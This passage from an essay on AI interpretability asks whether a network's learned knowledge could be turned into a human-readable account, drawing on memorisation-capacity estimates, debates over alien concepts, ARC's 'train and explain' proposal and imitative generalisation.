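If R has to include every exception, it may be very long. Researchers can estimate how much a network can store by training it on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so the network can improve only by memorising. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this with language models similar to GPT. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure also holds for a model with 8 billion, that model can store:

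8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

A book of plain text takes up about 600 KB, so this is about 6,000 books. Reading one a day would take more than 16 years.

The number of bits stored per parameter varies between studies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for a family of small transformers.

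| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters | Books of 600 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 6,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 GB | 3,300 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.78 GB | 1,300 |

These figures are for capacity, and a model may not need everything it could store. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more data than they could hold, the models began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples. Some of the 3.6 GB may therefore contain general methods that could be described in much less space. But the description would also have to define any concepts its readers lack, which would make it longer.

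A long account can still be readable. People can look up an encyclopaedia entry without reading the rest, and 6,000 books of separate facts would be far easier to use than a hundred books in which every page depended on every other.

### Could people learn every part?

The physicist David Deutsch has perhaps the most optimistic view of what people can understand. Fourmilab's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes humans as "universal explainers", who can in principle explain everything, either by proposing and criticising ideas for long enough or by building the tools they need. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* connects this to the Church–Turing thesis, which roughly means that any general-purpose computer can carry out every procedure that another can. People with enough paper can too, so another mind might be faster or have more memory, but it couldn't have a kind of thought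 that is impossible for us.

This argument is weakest in assuming that following a procedure means understanding it, since working through a network by hand doesn't make it readable. "In principle" also allows unlimited time, so a concept that takes 200 years of study would still count as understandable. The tools that Fourmilab's review mentions include computers and perhaps our "intellectually transcendent descendents". At some point, the person would be relying on the tool's understanding rather than their own.

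In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) thinks people may never understand some machine concepts, and he compares explaining them to teaching calculus to a cat. His more specific evidence is that networks that identify top quarks from the particles the quarks decay into do significantly better than traditional methods based on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but according to Schwartz, the network always does better than those quantities alone, and he expects this gap to grow.

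But the gap may exist because the network combines hundreds of small regularities, each of which a physicist could understand, and a handful of quantities would miss most of them. Schwartz's example shows that short readable models of these networks perform worse than the networks themselves, but it doesn't show that any single part of a network is beyond what humans can learn.

Schwartz also replies to Krenn and colleagues' view that a machine which understands something should be able to pass that knowledge on to a human. He objects that the usual comparison, explaining physics to a child, involves two minds with the same capacity. This seems right, but notation and training can extend what a single mind is able to understand. They let physics students learn things that no one could have explained to Newton in an afternoon.

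People would have less to learn if capable models tended to arrive at human concepts anyway. The *natural abstractions hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. Its supporters give the example of trees, a recurring pattern on Earth that observant aliens would notice too. Even a concept like betrayal, which depends on how human minds work, would be useful to any system that has to deal with people.

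Sceptics reply that many possible concepts are about equally useful, so a model could become as capable as people without learning human concepts. If some groups of things were as distinct as trees but people couldn't conceive of them, we wouldn't know we were missing them. Sceptics also point to image classifiers that are about as accurate as people on ImageNet but make mistakes people wouldn't, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion.

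One answer is that such classifiers have poor high-level concepts, and that ImageNet is narrow enough for a classifier to do well with them. A sceptic then suggested comparing the classifiers' mistakes with those of young children at the same level of ability. If concepts vary only on a single scale from worse to better, the mistakes should be the same. If they differ, there are probably several ways to divide the world into concepts.

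*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether an AI's concepts will be alien to us depends on the kind of concept. A more capable system will probably still recognise dogs and tables by much the same features as people do, because there may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog. But a system that surpasses human scientists will probably invent new theoretical concepts in mathematics and physics, just as we have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about fundamental physics while keeping their idea of a dog. It may also invent concepts for particular tasks, like the pawn, which people created for chess and would not have thought of without the game.

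This division is more convincing than a general prediction of shared or alien concepts. But human physicists also invented concepts that would have been alien to the Greeks, and students now learn them in a few years. So new concepts would probably take a lot of study, but their novelty is only weak evidence that people couldn't learn them. The natural abstractions hypothesis can't establish premise 3 by itself either, because even if most of a model's concepts are familiar, the claim also requires people to learn the rest.

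### Who would find it, and at what cost?

The matching sampling principle says that an explanation exists, which is little use if finding it is hopeless, as finding the simplest form of a program can be. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version. Let T be the training algorithm, which turns a string of random choices s into parameters θ. ARC proposes that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same s into an explanation π, with:

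time for E ≤ O(time for T)

E follows the training process and builds the explanation as the network's structure develops, so it doesn't have to decipher a finished network. If E takes the same time as T, the total running time doubles. ARC considers this a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe, and it is far less than Shah's factor of 50,000.

This takes little compute partly because no person has to read the explanation. One of ARC's current projects studies networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. There, the explanation π consists of large tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes that it can learn these tables during training, but it was still working on how to use them efficiently when it wrote *Competing with sampling*. Turning the tables into something a person could understand would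 be a separate project, and ARC does not estimate how much work that would take.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a way to avoid the conversion altogether, based on a proposal by Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. Instead of training a network and then reading it, developers would search directly for knowledge that people can use and that predicts the data well. The search looks for the instructions z with the highest value of:

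log (prior plausibility of z) + sum of log (probability of each correct label, given z)

People supply both kinds of judgement. Since nobody could rate every candidate, models learn to imitate the ratings.

The post's example is a set of dog photographs in which all the huskies happen to stand on snow. A network might learn that a white lower half means "husky" and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 labelled pictures and people only have to decide whether each one shows a husky:

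| Instructions | Log plausibility | Log probability of labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |
| Pages of numbers that nobody can interpret | −4.6 | −69.3 | −73.9 |

The wolf description and the snow rule fit the pictures equally well, but people find the snow rule much less plausible. The example generously rates the pages of numbers as plausible, but they still lose because people who can't use them have to guess the labels, so the method automatically penalises unreadable knowledge. People would then use the winning instructions to label new pictures, and a model would learn to imitate those labels.

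The main objection to a model made of written instructions for people to follow is that it may not compete with an ordinary network. People who look for features described in words may do worse than a network that recognises patterns without words. Writing down everything a vision model has learned would take an extremely long text, and text is hard to optimise because it has no gradient to follow. It is much less clear what instructions anyone could write for a subject like protein folding, which human senses aren't suited to.

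The post suggests replacing the text with a network whose parts have written labels, such as "dog ears" or "fluffy coat". This would be easier to search for and could leave some parts unexplained. But the search could label a snow detector as a husky detector, because the error makes no difference on the training pictures. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector ignores ears, tail and coat.

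According to the post, the readable object may not exist for every network, so imitative generalisation assumes premises 1 to 3 rather than supporting them. However, it would let developers measure the performance gap directly. They could run the search, train an ordinary network on the same data, and compare how the two score on new examples. The difference would show how much requiring readability reduces accuracy, at least with that search method.

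### What could still be true if a premise fails

If some networks perform well without any structural reason, the claim could still hold for a narrower class 𝓜. One candidate is networks trained under a constraint that favours short methods, as weight decay did for modular addition. Alternatively, R could contain a readable method plus a list of whatever the method doesn't explain. This would be useful if the list were short and people could see which answers came from it.

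A program could still use an explanation that never divides into parts people can understand. ARC's estimator is meant for this situation. It could detect a one-in-a-billion chance that a model will do something catastrophic without showing anyone why. Compact proofs could likewise guarantee a model's accuracy even if no one has read the whole proof. People would have to trust the program that checks the explanation, but that program could be far simpler than the model.

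Suppose instead that people can learn most but not all of a model's concepts. R could then keep the remaining parts as labelled black boxes, as Filan expected for some visual concepts. R's value would depend on how much of the computation happens inside those boxes. A player could learn a lot from a chess program with a readable plan and an opaque test for "this king is safe", but nothing from one with a single opaque box called "choose the best move".

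If cost is the only obstacle, an understandable version of every model still exists, but nobody can produce one for a large model. Developers might still pay to convert the part of a model behind one important behaviour, such as deception, as Gao and colleagues have suggested. They could also train a readable model from the start and accept lower performance. Whether they would probably depends on how much lower it is and on whether their competitors accept the same loss.
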